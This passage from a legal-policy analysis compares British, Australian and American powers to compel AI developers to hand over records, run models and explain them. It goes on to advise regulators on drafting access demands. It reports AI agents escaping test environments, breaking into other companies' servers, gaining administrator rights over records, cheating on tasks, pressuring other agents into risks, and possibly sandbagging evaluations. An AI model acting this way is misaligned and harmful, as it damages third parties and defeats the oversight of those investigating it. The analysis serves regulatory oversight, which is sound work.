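The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gives a comparable testing power to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Under section 69, the CMA can require a firm to obtain or generate information, to vary its usual conduct, and to perform a specified demonstration or test. For example, it could have a search engine show some users a different results page for a fortnight and report what they clicked. The Act also provides for interviews and for reports by skilled persons.

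The CMA has these powers for its work on firms with "strategic market status". It can give a firm this status for a particular digital activity if the firm has entrenched market power in that activity and its turnover exceeds £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in Britain. Its first designations, in October 2025, went to Google and Apple. The designation for Google's search business covered the AI-written answers on its results pages but not Gemini, Google's chatbot. The Act can therefore apply to a frontier developer because of its size in some market, but the CMA's questions would have to concern competition. The CMA could test whether a search engine favours its owner's AI answers, but it would have no obvious reason to test whether the model behind them can find flaws in software.

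Data protection law applies more directly to frontier developers, because they train models on text containing personal data and store users' conversations. The assessment notices described earlier let officials watch the processing, but section 146 of the Data Protection Act 2018 does not expressly give them a power like Ofcom's to order a test.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reduced the regulator's reliance on willing interviewees. It added section 148A, which lets the regulator require an individual to attend and answer questions if it suspects that an organisation has broken its main duties or that someone has committed an offence under the Act. The individual may be a current or former manager or worker. The regulator can issue an assessment notice without any suspicion, but it still needs volunteers for interviews under that notice. The 2025 Act also lets the regulator require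 an organisation to commission a report from an approved expert.

The regulator's questions must concern personal data, but many safety incidents involve such data. If an agent under test broke into another company's customer database, the regulator could ask how the developer had configured the test and who was monitoring it. It would find it harder to justify asking how well the same agent writes malware.

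### Australia: standard powers awaiting a trigger

The Australian Parliament's *Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014* (2021) contains a standard set of powers for regulators. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Drafting Direction No. 3.5A* (2023) explains that each power takes effect only when another Act adopts it. This gives Parliament a chance to consider each adoption.

Once an Act has adopted the monitoring powers, officials may enter premises with the occupier's consent or under a warrant. To get a warrant, they must satisfy a magistrate that access is reasonably necessary to find out whether someone is complying with the law, but they don't need to suspect a breach. They may examine and test things on the premises. Under section 20, they may also operate electronic equipment and copy relevant data from it. If they need an expert to operate it properly, section 21 lets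 them secure the equipment until one arrives, normally for up to 24 hours. Officials may bring in a specialist if the Act that adopted the powers allows for such helpers, and the Attorney-General's Department gives access to electronic data as one reason for doing so.

An Australian official can thus operate the computer directly, which the British tax inspector described earlier may not do. But this is of little use if the official does not know which of forty stored models to load. Under section 24 of the Act, officials who entered by consent may ask questions, but only those with a warrant may require anyone on the premises to answer. Section 31 requires the occupier, or whoever appears to represent the occupier, to provide all reasonable facilities and assistance for the execution of a warrant. An engineer on the premises can therefore be required to answer questions under a warrant,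 but the duty to help with the machines falls on the company and its representative there.

No Australian Act adopts these powers for the safety of frontier models. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws rather than new mandatory rules for high-risk AI. The closest route is privacy law, because 2024 amendments adopted the monitoring and investigation powers for the Privacy Act. The privacy regulator could use them at a developer's Sydney office, with much the same limits on subject matter as its British counterpart.

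Parliament could change this quickly, since a future AI statute would need only a few clauses to give its regulator the whole set of powers. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *2021 Amendments to the Regulatory Powers Act*, officials can now also monitor "matters", where previously they could check only compliance with a provision or the accuracy of information supplied under one. A suitably worded AI statute might let officials monitor the state of a developer's safeguards without first identifying a rule that the developer may have broken.

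### Australia: assistance orders for the police

Under section 3LA of Australia's Crimes Act 1914, police who have a search warrant can ask a magistrate to order a named person to provide any information or assistance that is reasonable and necessary to let police get into a computer, copy its data, or turn the data into a form they can understand. The magistrate must be satisfied that there are reasonable grounds to suspect the computer holds evidence of an offence. The person must also have a listed connection with the computer, such as owning, using or administering it or working for its owner, and must know something useful about it or its protections. A system administrator who is not suspected of any offence can therefore receive an order.

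This is much like the situation of an AI auditor, where an official has a machine to inspect and an employee knows how to open it. But the order requires a criminal investigation. If an AI agent broke into an Australian company's network, police might suspect a computer offence, but they would need to connect a person's state of mind to what the agent did. The order covers access, copying and conversion, so police could use it to get the logs of the break-in from the developer's systems in a readable form. It gives them little basis for making the engineer run the agent again to see whether it repeats the attack.

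Australia's 2018 amendments to its Telecommunications Act, which Parliament wrote with encrypted messages in mind, impose a broader duty. Police and intelligence agencies can require communications providers to supply technical information, or to install, test or use software, when this helps to enforce the law on serious crimes or to protect national security. Providers include companies that offer an electronic service to users in Australia, and a chatbot would seem to be such a service. An agency that used the power for a general audit of a model would first have to show how the audit served one of those purposes.

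### The Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the federal body best placed to question frontier developers. It polices unfair or deceptive business practices and unfair competition, and it has two main ways to compel information.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can issue a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. It can require a company or an individual to produce documents and objects, answer written questions, file reports and give testimony. The FTC must first authorise an investigation and have reason to believe that the recipient may have relevant material or information. The law defines documents to include logs, electronic files and other stored data, so a demand could in principle cover transcripts and even model weights. When the FTC seeks testimony from a company rather than a particular individual, the company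 chooses who will speak for it. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a court to enforce the demand.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission order companies to file special reports about their business and practices, even when it suspects no breach. It used this power in January 2024 to study partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, sending orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies to report on chatbots that act as companions, including how the companies test for harm to children. The companies had to describe their testing in writing, but section 6(b) did not entitle FTC staff to watch it.

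Neither power expressly covers entering premises, operating a system or demonstrating one. The FTC could ask how often a model refuses a certain kind of request, and a company that had never measured this might answer that it did not know. The Commission would then have to argue that a duty to report includes a duty to run the tests needed to answer. That argument is familiar for figures a company can compile from its own records, but it would have to go much further to cover a new evaluation that takes engineers two weeks.

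Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry on 30 September. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry had already been under way for weeks. If the FTC uses civil investigative demands, it can take testimony as well as documents. If it uses section 6(b), it will get only written reports. Either way, any case it brings must fall within its remit, which covers only some safety incidents. If a developer told customers that its test environments were sealed and its agents then got out, that would raise an ordinary question of deception. If the developer had made no such claim, the FTC would have to argue that the testing itself was unfair, which means showing that it caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.

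American courts can also order technical help in support of a warrant, under the All Writs Act of 1789. In 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone, which would have required its engineers to write new software. Apple objected, and the government dropped the request after finding another way in. No appeals court decided how much skilled work a judge can demand from a company's staff.

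### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people, and to a lesser degree businesses, against unreasonable searches. Congress could give an agency stronger inspection powers than the FTC has, but three Supreme Court decisions indicate the form those powers would have to take.

In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's demand for reports from salt producers to check whether they were obeying an earlier order. The Court set a test for such demands that is easy to meet. The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too vague, and the information must be reasonably relevant. An agency may investigate merely to assure itself that a company is obeying the law. Demands that AI developers provide documents and written answers should usually pass this test.

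Entering a workplace is harder. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a federal safety inspector tried to inspect the working area of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The statute allowed inspections without a warrant, but the owner refused, and the Court sided with him. An inspector who is refused entry normally needs a warrant, though the standard for getting one is lower than in a criminal case. It is enough that the agency chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. An AI inspectorate could therefore visit each large developer in rotation without suspecting any of them, provided a judge first approved the plan's application. The Court also remarked that an employer has no reasonable expectation of privacy in what employees see in their daily work. A company can thus keep an inspector without a warrant out of the server room, but it has no Fourth Amendment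 ground for stopping an engineer from describing it. Whether the engineer must speak is a separate question that involves the Fifth Amendment and whistleblower protection laws.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, because a hotel had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty for refusing. An agency can meet this requirement simply by issuing a subpoena and letting the company contest it, and in urgent cases officials can secure the records in the meantime. The courts would probably strike down a law that let officials demand transcripts from AI developers on the spot and fined them for any delay.

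An exception allows the government to inspect businesses in closely regulated industries without a warrant. In *Patel*, the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining, and vehicle scrapyards. A developer would point out that the list is short and that AI has had little regulation. The government's best reply draws on the Court's observation in the same case that running a hotel poses no "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Legislators who regulate frontier models because a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people are claiming that these models do pose such a risk. Even so, the exception requires a regulatory scheme detailed enough to substitute for a warrant, and the United States does not yet have one for AI.

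None of these cases settles how the Constitution applies to an order to run a test. If a company ran the test on its own machines and submitted the results, a court might compare the order to a demand for a report. An order that let officials direct the company's engineers on site would look more like the inspection in *Barlow's*. Congress could avoid most of the difficulty by giving companies the right to have a judge review an order before they comply, though this would cause some delay.

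### Auditors whom the developer hires

New American laws instead require developers to pay an outsider to examine them. Illinois was the first state to require this of frontier developers. The audit duty in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From January 2028, they must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they manage catastrophic risk.

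The access clause entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It does not mention staff or systems. An auditor could try to argue that "materials" includes a running model, though the word more naturally means things one can read. The developer may also forbid the auditor from taking notes or making copies, and may require all review to take place on its premises. Under these terms, an auditor could read a transcript but could not take it away to check it.

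The same section requires the auditor to assess whether the developer has designated and empowered senior people to carry out its framework. An auditor would struggle to judge this from an organisation chart. The Act requires audits to follow generally accepted standards, which in financial auditing include questioning management. If the company prevents this, a financial auditor can qualify the opinion or decline to give one. An Illinois auditor may have the same leverage, which could be considerable because the developer needs a signed report. However, the developer also chooses the next year's auditor, which could weaken that leverage.

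Unlike the Illinois law, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 do not require annual third-party audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled substantially on those two statutes, so Illinois adds the audit to their shared requirements for published frameworks and incident reports. Because the RAISE Act requires no audit, it has no clause on auditors' access.

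California has since legislated on the auditors themselves. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill through to enactment, includes a summary saying that a state agency must act by January 2028 on the selection and regulation of independent verification organisations. The summary mentions no duty for a developer to hire one or give one access. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, an analysis of an earlier draft, defined the relevant audits as checks on compliance with state law or assessments against an advanced safety standard. These laws may make auditors more competent and trustworthy, but developers can apparently still decline to be audited.

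The fullest access clause is in the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require large developers, those with at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years and revenue above $50 million, to undergo a yearly audit of compliance with their own frameworks. Very large developers, with spending of at least $10 billion and revenue above $5 billion, would also have to retain a federally licensed verification organisation to judge continuously whether their safeguards are adequate.

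The compliance audit closely follows the Illinois text, but the access clause differs. The auditor would get "timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems" and other necessary information. Very large developers would have to give their verification organisation similar access on request. They could impose only security rules that are reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The organisation would have to describe in its report any material limit on its access.

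Even this clause doesn't let an auditor compel anyone. The developer has the duty to grant access to personnel. If an engineer refused to meet the verification organisation, the organisation could report the gap and refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could seek a penalty and an injunction against the company. The company might then press the engineer to cooperate, but the engineer would not have broken any rule in the bill. "Personnel" probably doesn't include former employees. A British skilled person would be in a stronger position than any of these American auditors, because current and former staff owe the skilled person a direct duty to help.

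The bill gives officials little access of their own. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings or after a serious incident, but the licensed organisation would carry it out. The Under Secretary could also see the unredacted report and its supporting materials. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If the department had published methods for a technical assessment, the Secretary would have to prepare one before making the formal finding for such an order. The bill contains no subpoena power, no right of entry and no duty to give the Secretary's own experts a working copy of the model, so the Secretary could order a company to stop using a model that no federal official had been able to test.

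If passed, the bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning third-party audits of catastrophic risk, expressly including requirements to provide access to models, weights or training data for such audits. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the kind of law this bar is meant to cover. A stronger federal access clause would replace Illinois's weaker one, but no state could then adopt a law closer to the British model. General laws that do not target AI developers would remain in force, so a state attorney general could still use ordinary consumer protection powers.

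One attraction of hired auditors is that they largely avoid the argument over warrants, since the developer invites them in. But a statute that required a developer to open its systems to a private examiner acting for the government might still face a Fourth Amendment challenge. The developer could cite *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), in which the US Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railways carried out under federal rules.

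The table below shows how the three countries handle the four kinds of power distinguished at the start: the power to require someone to hand over material, give access, operate a system or explain it. The last column covers private auditors, who have no official powers of their own.

| | Britain | Australia | United States: officials | United States: hired auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over existing material | Yes, to Ofcom, the CMA and the data protection regulator | Yes, under a warrant, once an Act adopts the standard powers | Yes, through FTC demands | Illinois: necessary materials. FRONTIER bill: also records |
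| Give access to a system | Ofcom can view it live; the data protection regulator can watch processing | Officials may operate equipment themselves; police can obtain an order for help with access | No express FTC power; entry against refusal normally needs a warrant | Illinois: not named. FRONTIER bill: yes |
| Operate the system or generate new data | Yes, through tests for Ofcom and the CMA | Officials may test things on the premises, with help from the occupier | Written reports; a duty to run new experiments is doubtful | FRONTIER bill: possible through access to systems, and officials could order a new assessment |
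| Explain | Yes; Ofcom and the data protection regulator can also summon individuals they need for an investigation | Under a warrant, anyone on the premises must answer | Written answers and testimony | Illinois: not named. FRONTIER bill: access to staff, who owe no duty themselves |
| Main obstacle for an audit of a frontier model | The question must concern online harms, competition or personal data | No Act adopts the standard powers for AI safety | The question must concern consumer protection or competition | The auditor depends on the developer, and FRONTIER is only a bill |

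## Writing the demand for access and help

Many lawyers will advise a developer to do exactly what a demand for access requires and no more, so the official who drafts it has to foresee what the audit will need, often before seeing any of the company's systems. The steps in writing a demand are much the same under all the laws described so far, although none of those laws supports every step for a frontier model.

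In a hypothetical case, a developer's AI agents got out of their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's servers. A regulator has decided to investigate and is drafting its demand.

### The question

The demand should begin with the question the audit has to answer, because the company, and perhaps a court, will judge everything else against it. Under Article 92(4) of the AI Act, a request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, stressed this in its response to the Commission's draft rules, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026).

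A narrow question, such as whether the agents entered the servers on a particular night, is easy to defend, but the company can answer it with a page of logs. If the regulator asks more broadly whether the company manages its risks well, the company can object that the request is disproportionate, or comply by sending so many documents that a small team could spend its whole investigation reading them. Orrick's *The EU AI Act*, a law firm's note for AI companies, warns that in competition cases a Commission request for additional information can cover hundreds of thousands of documents, plus the drafts of each.

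In the hypothetical case, the regulator might ask how the agents got out and whether the same models would do it again. It needs logs and test settings to answer the first question, and it has to run the models to answer the second.

A regulator should also choose the dates its investigation covers, and reserve the right to extend them if the evidence suggests that relevant events happened outside them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent six days on OpenAI's premises in the summer of 2026 studying the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI set a period for the study that ended on 13 July, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

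### Preservation

The regulator should order the company to keep its evidence before discussing anything else, because any discussion reveals what the investigation is about. The European Commission did this with the social media platform X after X's chatbot Grok produced sexual images of minors. It ordered X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of 2026, although it had not yet opened an investigation, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*. GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* reported that the order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms. CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* gives the Digital Services Act as the order's legal basis.

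A demand for "all documents and data" works well for emails, but it leaves some doubt about whether a company must keep a model's weights and, if so, whether it must keep them in working order. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI told METR that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model involved, so METR could not query it. Shutting down a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, and a simple ban on deletion would still allow that. But the regulator in the hypothetical case needs to run the model. Its order should let the company shut the agents down but require it to keep a copy it can restart, along with the software, system prompts and tool settings from the test.

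The order should also require an immediate copy of any record that can still change. On 20 July, a week after the period METR was studying, OpenAI copied the message board its agents had used. By then the agents had gained administrator rights that could have let them edit it. METR thought it unlikely that they had materially altered the board but could not rule it out. The transcripts METR received had no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct the timestamps within the time and computing limits. A regulator should therefore ask the company to keep the original logs as well as any tidier version it exports.

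A very broad order also creates problems. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep chatbot output it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to erase. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the continuing duty ended that autumn. In the hypothetical case, the regulator can reasonably freeze everything from the test environment, but it would need a specific reason to freeze customers' conversations.

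Since the Commission has no express power to order a company to retain a model, it might have to demand copies immediately through a formal request for information. The risk of fines may also deter some companies from destroying evidence. Orrick describes a competition case about industrial bags in which the Commission raised a fine by 10%, or €10.5 million, because an employee had destroyed a document, even though the company later produced a copy.

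### The model versions

If the demand refers only to "the model", the company can supply the version it currently sells. A product name has the same weakness, because it may cover several versions. Internal identifiers are precise, but outsiders rarely know them. Describing versions by what they did is usually safer, for example "every model that ran in the test environment between 1 June and 31 July". The demand can then give the company three days to list the identifiers and let the regulator add to the list.

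The regulator must also specify which safeguards should be on. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked the Commission to state that its powers cover models both with and without their safety measures. The final regulation doesn't include this, so the regulator has to state it in each decision. In the hypothetical case, the company had switched off its filters against hacking for the test, as developers often do to measure hacking ability. Testing the public version would show what customers can do with the model, but little about why the agents escaped.

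A developer may object that the version without safeguards is the most dangerous one to share. That danger is a good reason to run it on isolated machines at the company, but a weak reason to refuse to run it at all. Unreleased versions raise the separate legal doubt about models still in testing. The regulator should request them in their own paragraph, so that a court can reject it and leave the rest of the demand in force.

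### The level of access

Developers and safety campaigners disagree most about how deep access should go. CCIA Europe wanted API access to be the preferred method, with anything deeper as a last resort. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that controlled API access, joint testing or secure computing environments could fully meet the Commission's needs. It wanted the Commission to drop source code, weights and employee-level access from its list.

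Uuk replied that tests through an API miss some of the risks the Act is supposed to control. He cited METR's warning that its tests of OpenAI's o3 model were not robust to sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model). In his view, only access to the model's internal reasoning could have revealed sandbagging.

Both sides are partly right, because access to a model's reasoning does not require a copy of its weights. The regulator in the hypothetical case needs the agents' raw chains of thought and the means to rerun the test with the same tools. It might also need to examine the model's internal activity if it suspects the model is hiding something. The company's engineers can provide all of this on company machines.

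The Commission's reply to these objections has to be inferred from the changes it made. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* summarises the draft, and the final regulation contains the same kinds of access, including weights and employee-level access. BSA had complained that the draft set no necessity test. The final text requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, a looser standard than BSA wanted. The Commission therefore seems to have accepted that the depth of access should depend on its purpose, but not that it must always try an API first.

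BSA also objected to the power to "modify" a system's state, because officials might alter a model while customers were using it. The Commission kept the word, but an official can address the concern by asking for a separate copy that no customers use.

It is harder to answer BSA's objection that a developer may run its model on another company's cloud and have no right to let officials into it. The demand should require the developer to name the host and use whatever rights its contract gives it. For access beyond those rights, the regulator may need a separate order against the host.

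A company could satisfy a demand for "full access" with a login that opens the main dashboard but few of the tools behind it. Tying the access to a person is better, for example by requesting the same permissions as the employee who led the company's own inquiry into the incident.

### Help, by role

If the demand requires only "reasonable cooperation", the company can comply by sending someone who has never started a model. The table shows how the regulator in the hypothetical case might divide the work.

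| Help needed | Who should give it | What a company might do if the demand is vague |
|---|---|---|
| Start the named version with its original settings | The engineer who ran it for the test | Supply a password and a manual |
| Set up the original test again | The researcher who designed it | Run a newer version with the fault already fixed |
| Export records using the regulator's own search terms | An engineer with access to the full store | Choose the terms itself and send a selection |
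| Explain what the logs leave out | The engineer who maintains them | Send a list of field names |
| Fix faults and grant permissions within four hours | A manager with authority to do both | Put each request in the ordinary support queue |

The table mostly describes people by what they did, which makes it harder for the company to substitute someone who knows less. If the demand used job titles, the company could choose the least informed person with that title. The regulator could name individuals, but it may not know who they are, and people change jobs. The demand should also require the company to provide whoever took over the work if the person described has left.

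If the law binds only the company, the demand has to require the company to make a suitable person available. If the law also binds individuals, the regulator can send the demand directly to an engineer, which helps if the company claims that nobody is free.

### Time and computing capacity

A demand usually needs more than one deadline, because the company can preserve records the same day and list its model versions within three days but may need two weeks to rebuild a test environment. A deadline for granting access also doesn't set how long the access must last. Uuk asked for evaluation periods that match the complexity and risk of the model, but under the final regulation, each decision sets the length. METR's experience suggests allowing plenty of extra time. It planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits, partly because the first sets of records were incomplete.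 The regulator could ask for thirty days of access, counted from the day everything works rather than the day the company sends a password.

The hypothetical case also shows why the order should specify throughput. Suppose the agents left 1,300 transcripts of 5 million tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). The total is 6.5 billion tokens, far more than a team of officials can read, so they need an AI model to read the transcripts. One pass takes about 163 minutes at 40 million tokens a minute, the limit OpenAI gave METR at the start of its work, and about 16 minutes at 400 million, the limit at the end.

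Either speed is enough for one pass, but the auditors may need several. They may notice that some agents used a code word and search all the transcripts for it, then find that their instructions to the reading model were unclear and have to start again. In an eight-hour day, the slower connection allows almost three passes and the faster one 29. If the company offered an account limited to 2 million tokens a minute, a single pass would take more than two days. The auditors might then leave with most of the transcripts unread, even if the company had delivered every one complete and on time.

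The order should set a rate that the company must sustain, because a daily cap can cut off access by mid-morning even when the limit per minute is high. It should also leave a margin for long transcripts. A transcript of 5 million tokens is too long for many models to read at once, so the auditors have to split it into overlapping parts, which adds to the total number of tokens.

The order must also cover the reading model's filters. METR had trouble with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters until OpenAI gave it a version of the model without them. The order should also specify who pays. METR used roughly $400,000 of free credits in six days. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an entire audit at their lowest assurance level would cost $300,000 to $600,000.

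A developer may object that such a rate takes capacity away from its customers. The regulator can reduce the burden by asking for the high rate only on days when its team is working. It could also read the transcripts on its own computers, but then it would have to keep them safe.

### Where the auditors work

BSA's strongest argument against handing over weights is that someone might steal them. It cites a 2024 RAND report that lists 38 ways to attack them. A thief with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. BSA also worries that European demands would encourage similar ones from governments with weaker security or less respect for the law.

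Thieves target evaluators. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to METR's account for publicly available models and used $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks before anyone noticed, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. In May, METR detected attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models. METR doesn't believe either group reached sensitive information, but it would be hard to justify giving an organisation of METR's size a copy of a frontier model's weights.

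| | On the company's premises | Remote access | Copies taken away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Deep access, with staff close by | More time, and the auditors' own tools | The company can't slow or stop the work |
| Main danger | The company may watch, and visits end | A stolen password, or a slow connection | Theft or a leak that nobody can reverse |
| Best suited to | Weights and versions without safeguards | Long series of tests | Logs and selected transcripts |
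| What the order should fix | A private room, isolated machines, return visits | Speed, permissions, duration | Encryption, named holders, a deletion date |

In the hypothetical case, the regulator could use all three. It would run the model without its safeguards on the premises, repeat milder tests remotely, and take away copies of the logs. The weights would stay where they are, which would also set a less dangerous precedent for other governments.

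Technology may eventually reduce the need for site visits. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip where the developer and the evaluator can each keep their material hidden from the other. So far the trial has covered only small systems not in commercial use.

The dispute over access logs is sharper when auditors work on the developer's machines. The draft regulation would have let the Commission order developers to "disable and remove" logging measures, while the final version mentions only disabling them. CCIA Europe argued that disabling logs conflicts with the developer's duty under Article 55 of the AI Act to protect its models, and BSA proposed a logging protocol agreed by both sides. Uuk supported the Commission's power because it would stop developers from watching the tests. A demand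 could partly meet both concerns by letting the company record who logged in and how much data left the building, but not what the auditors typed.

### Trade secrets and personal data

Secrecy alone rarely justifies refusing a lawful demand. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which BSA cites to argue for protecting model weights, leaves in place laws that oblige companies to disclose secrets to public authorities. But a developer can expect a regulator to protect its trade secrets, so the demand should set out who may see the material, where they will keep it and when they will delete it. It can limit especially sensitive items to two or three members of the team.

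Once formal proceedings are open, the European Commission can require a company to mark its secrets and justify each claim of secrecy. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. When the Commission plans to disclose something the company considers secret, the company has a week to object. CCIA Europe considered a week too short when many documents are in dispute, but the Commission kept that deadline. It lengthened the minimum time for answering its preliminary findings from 14 days to 21, though CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks.

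CCIA Europe also wanted outside experts to delete any information they hold when their contracts end. The final regulation extends the safeguards in Article 78(2) of the AI Act to experts. Those safeguards require authorities to ask only for data they strictly need, protect it, and delete it once they no longer need it.

Users' personal data needs different precautions because the people it concerns usually have no say. The regulator could take a random sample of conversations with names removed. In the New York Times case, the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. Removing names protects users less when they describe their illness, employer and town in the same message. Officials could instead read such conversations on the company's premises and take away only their notes.

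Test transcripts can also have this problem, even though no customer took part. In the hypothetical case, the agents broke into a real company, so the transcripts may contain its passwords and its customers' details. The demand should require the developer to flag such material and keep it in the evidence, but let officials work from a masked copy where they can.

### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

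A developer may also argue that a trade agreement protects its source code. Several agreements restrict governments' power to demand code, mainly to stop them from making foreign companies reveal it as a condition of entering a market. Each agreement protects only code owned by someone from another member country.

| Agreement | What it forbids | Main exceptions for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA (United States, Mexico, Canada), Article 19.16 | Requiring source code, or algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | A regulator may require a company to preserve code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection or examination, with safeguards against disclosure |
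| CPTPP (twelve countries, including Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia), Article 14.17 | Requiring source code of mass-market software as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | None expressly for investigations; regulators may require changes to code to make it comply with the law, and general exceptions apply |
| EU–UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement, Article 207 | Requiring source code at all | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators that protect the safety of users online; general exceptions may also apply |

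American developers get limited help from these clauses, because the United States is not in the CPTPP and the EU–UK agreement protects only European and British owners. An American company could rely on the USMCA against Canada or Mexico, but not against the Commission or Ofcom. A French developer could cite the EU–UK agreement against Ofcom, which would reply that the Online Safety Act exists to protect users online. That reply would be less convincing if the audit tested whether a model can attack a bank.

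Whether the clauses cover weights is also doubtful. Weights are numbers produced by training, not code written by engineers, so they are hard to describe as an algorithm expressed in source code. The clauses apply more clearly to the programs that train, run and test the model. A regulator can often avoid the dispute by asking the company to run and explain those programs, without demanding their source code.

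Public Citizen's *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) calls the agreement's exception limited and warns of disastrous effects on technology regulation. CCIA's *Comments on USMCA Review* (2025) argues that the agreement's digital rules have proved flexible enough for regulators and that other countries have copied many of them. BSA's *Comments on the Operation of the USMCA* defends the digital rules as a cornerstone of American economic and national security strategy.

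The industry's case is fairly good for investigations of a particular incident, which the exception plainly covers. It is weaker for a rule requiring every developer to deposit its code before selling a model, which is close to what the clause forbids. Regular audits fall in between. Under the USMCA, a regulator that names the company, the incident and the question it wants to answer is in a much stronger position than one that asks for source code in general.

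## Having staff run the systems and export the records

Once the company in the hypothetical case has accepted the demand, its staff have to run the models that escaped for the officials and export the records of what those models did. Competition inspectors have long practice in exporting records, so officials can borrow most of their procedure for that task, but they have much less to borrow for running a model.

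### Who sits at the keyboard

Officials could operate the systems themselves. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4) of Council Regulation* (2024), competition inspectors may search a company's IT environment, including its cloud services, using its built-in functions or forensic software they bring. The company's representatives may watch but not interfere. This works well for email because companies' email systems are much alike. But a tool for launching AI agents may exist at only one company, and an official who misreads a setting could start ten thousand agents instead of ten.

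It is usually safer for an engineer to type while an official reads each command before it runs. The note also allows this, since inspectors can have staff run specific commands. The Commission punishes companies that neglect such tasks. In 2012 it fined two Czech energy companies a total of €2.5 million for obstructing an inspection in which they failed to block an email account, according to Mondaq's *Dawn raids commission issues revised guidance on cooperation and seizure*.

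An engineer who types in the officials' inputs also sees them. When the officials want to test the model on inputs the company hasn't seen, the engineer can start the model, confirm that it responds, and leave the room while an official loads the inputs. The engineer would return only if something breaks.

The officials should choose the inputs, but they should take seriously the engineers' suggestions about which tasks produced odd behaviour. In the hypothetical case, they might run the original test unchanged and then alter one thing at a time, for example by telling the agents that some tasks may be impossible.

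They should also set the number of runs in advance and keep every run. A model can respond differently to the same input, so a single run shows little, and engineers routinely discard runs that end in an error. METR found that some agents in the attack on Hugging Face crashed their own runs while experimenting with ways to cheat. An engineer who discarded those runs could have lost some of the most informative results.

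### Recording the set-up

A result is of little use unless someone can later establish what produced it. For each run, the officials need the model's internal identifier and a hash of its weights, which is a short code, computed from the weights, that changes if anyone alters them. They also need the system prompt, the tools and network connections available to the agent, the safeguards in force, and the agent's time limit.

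That last item is easy to overlook. In the Hugging Face attack, agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to take risks for the group. A rerun in which every agent had a generous budget might never reproduce this behavior.

Officials can check their notes against the company's own account of the work. Under the Commission's note, the company may have to tell inspectors what instructions it gave its employees, and these can reveal more than the log files. Suppose an official asks for the agents "as they ran in July" and a manager tells the engineer to use the current default settings. The log would record a successful run, and inspectors could tell only from the manager's message that it was the wrong one.

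### When staff have to build something

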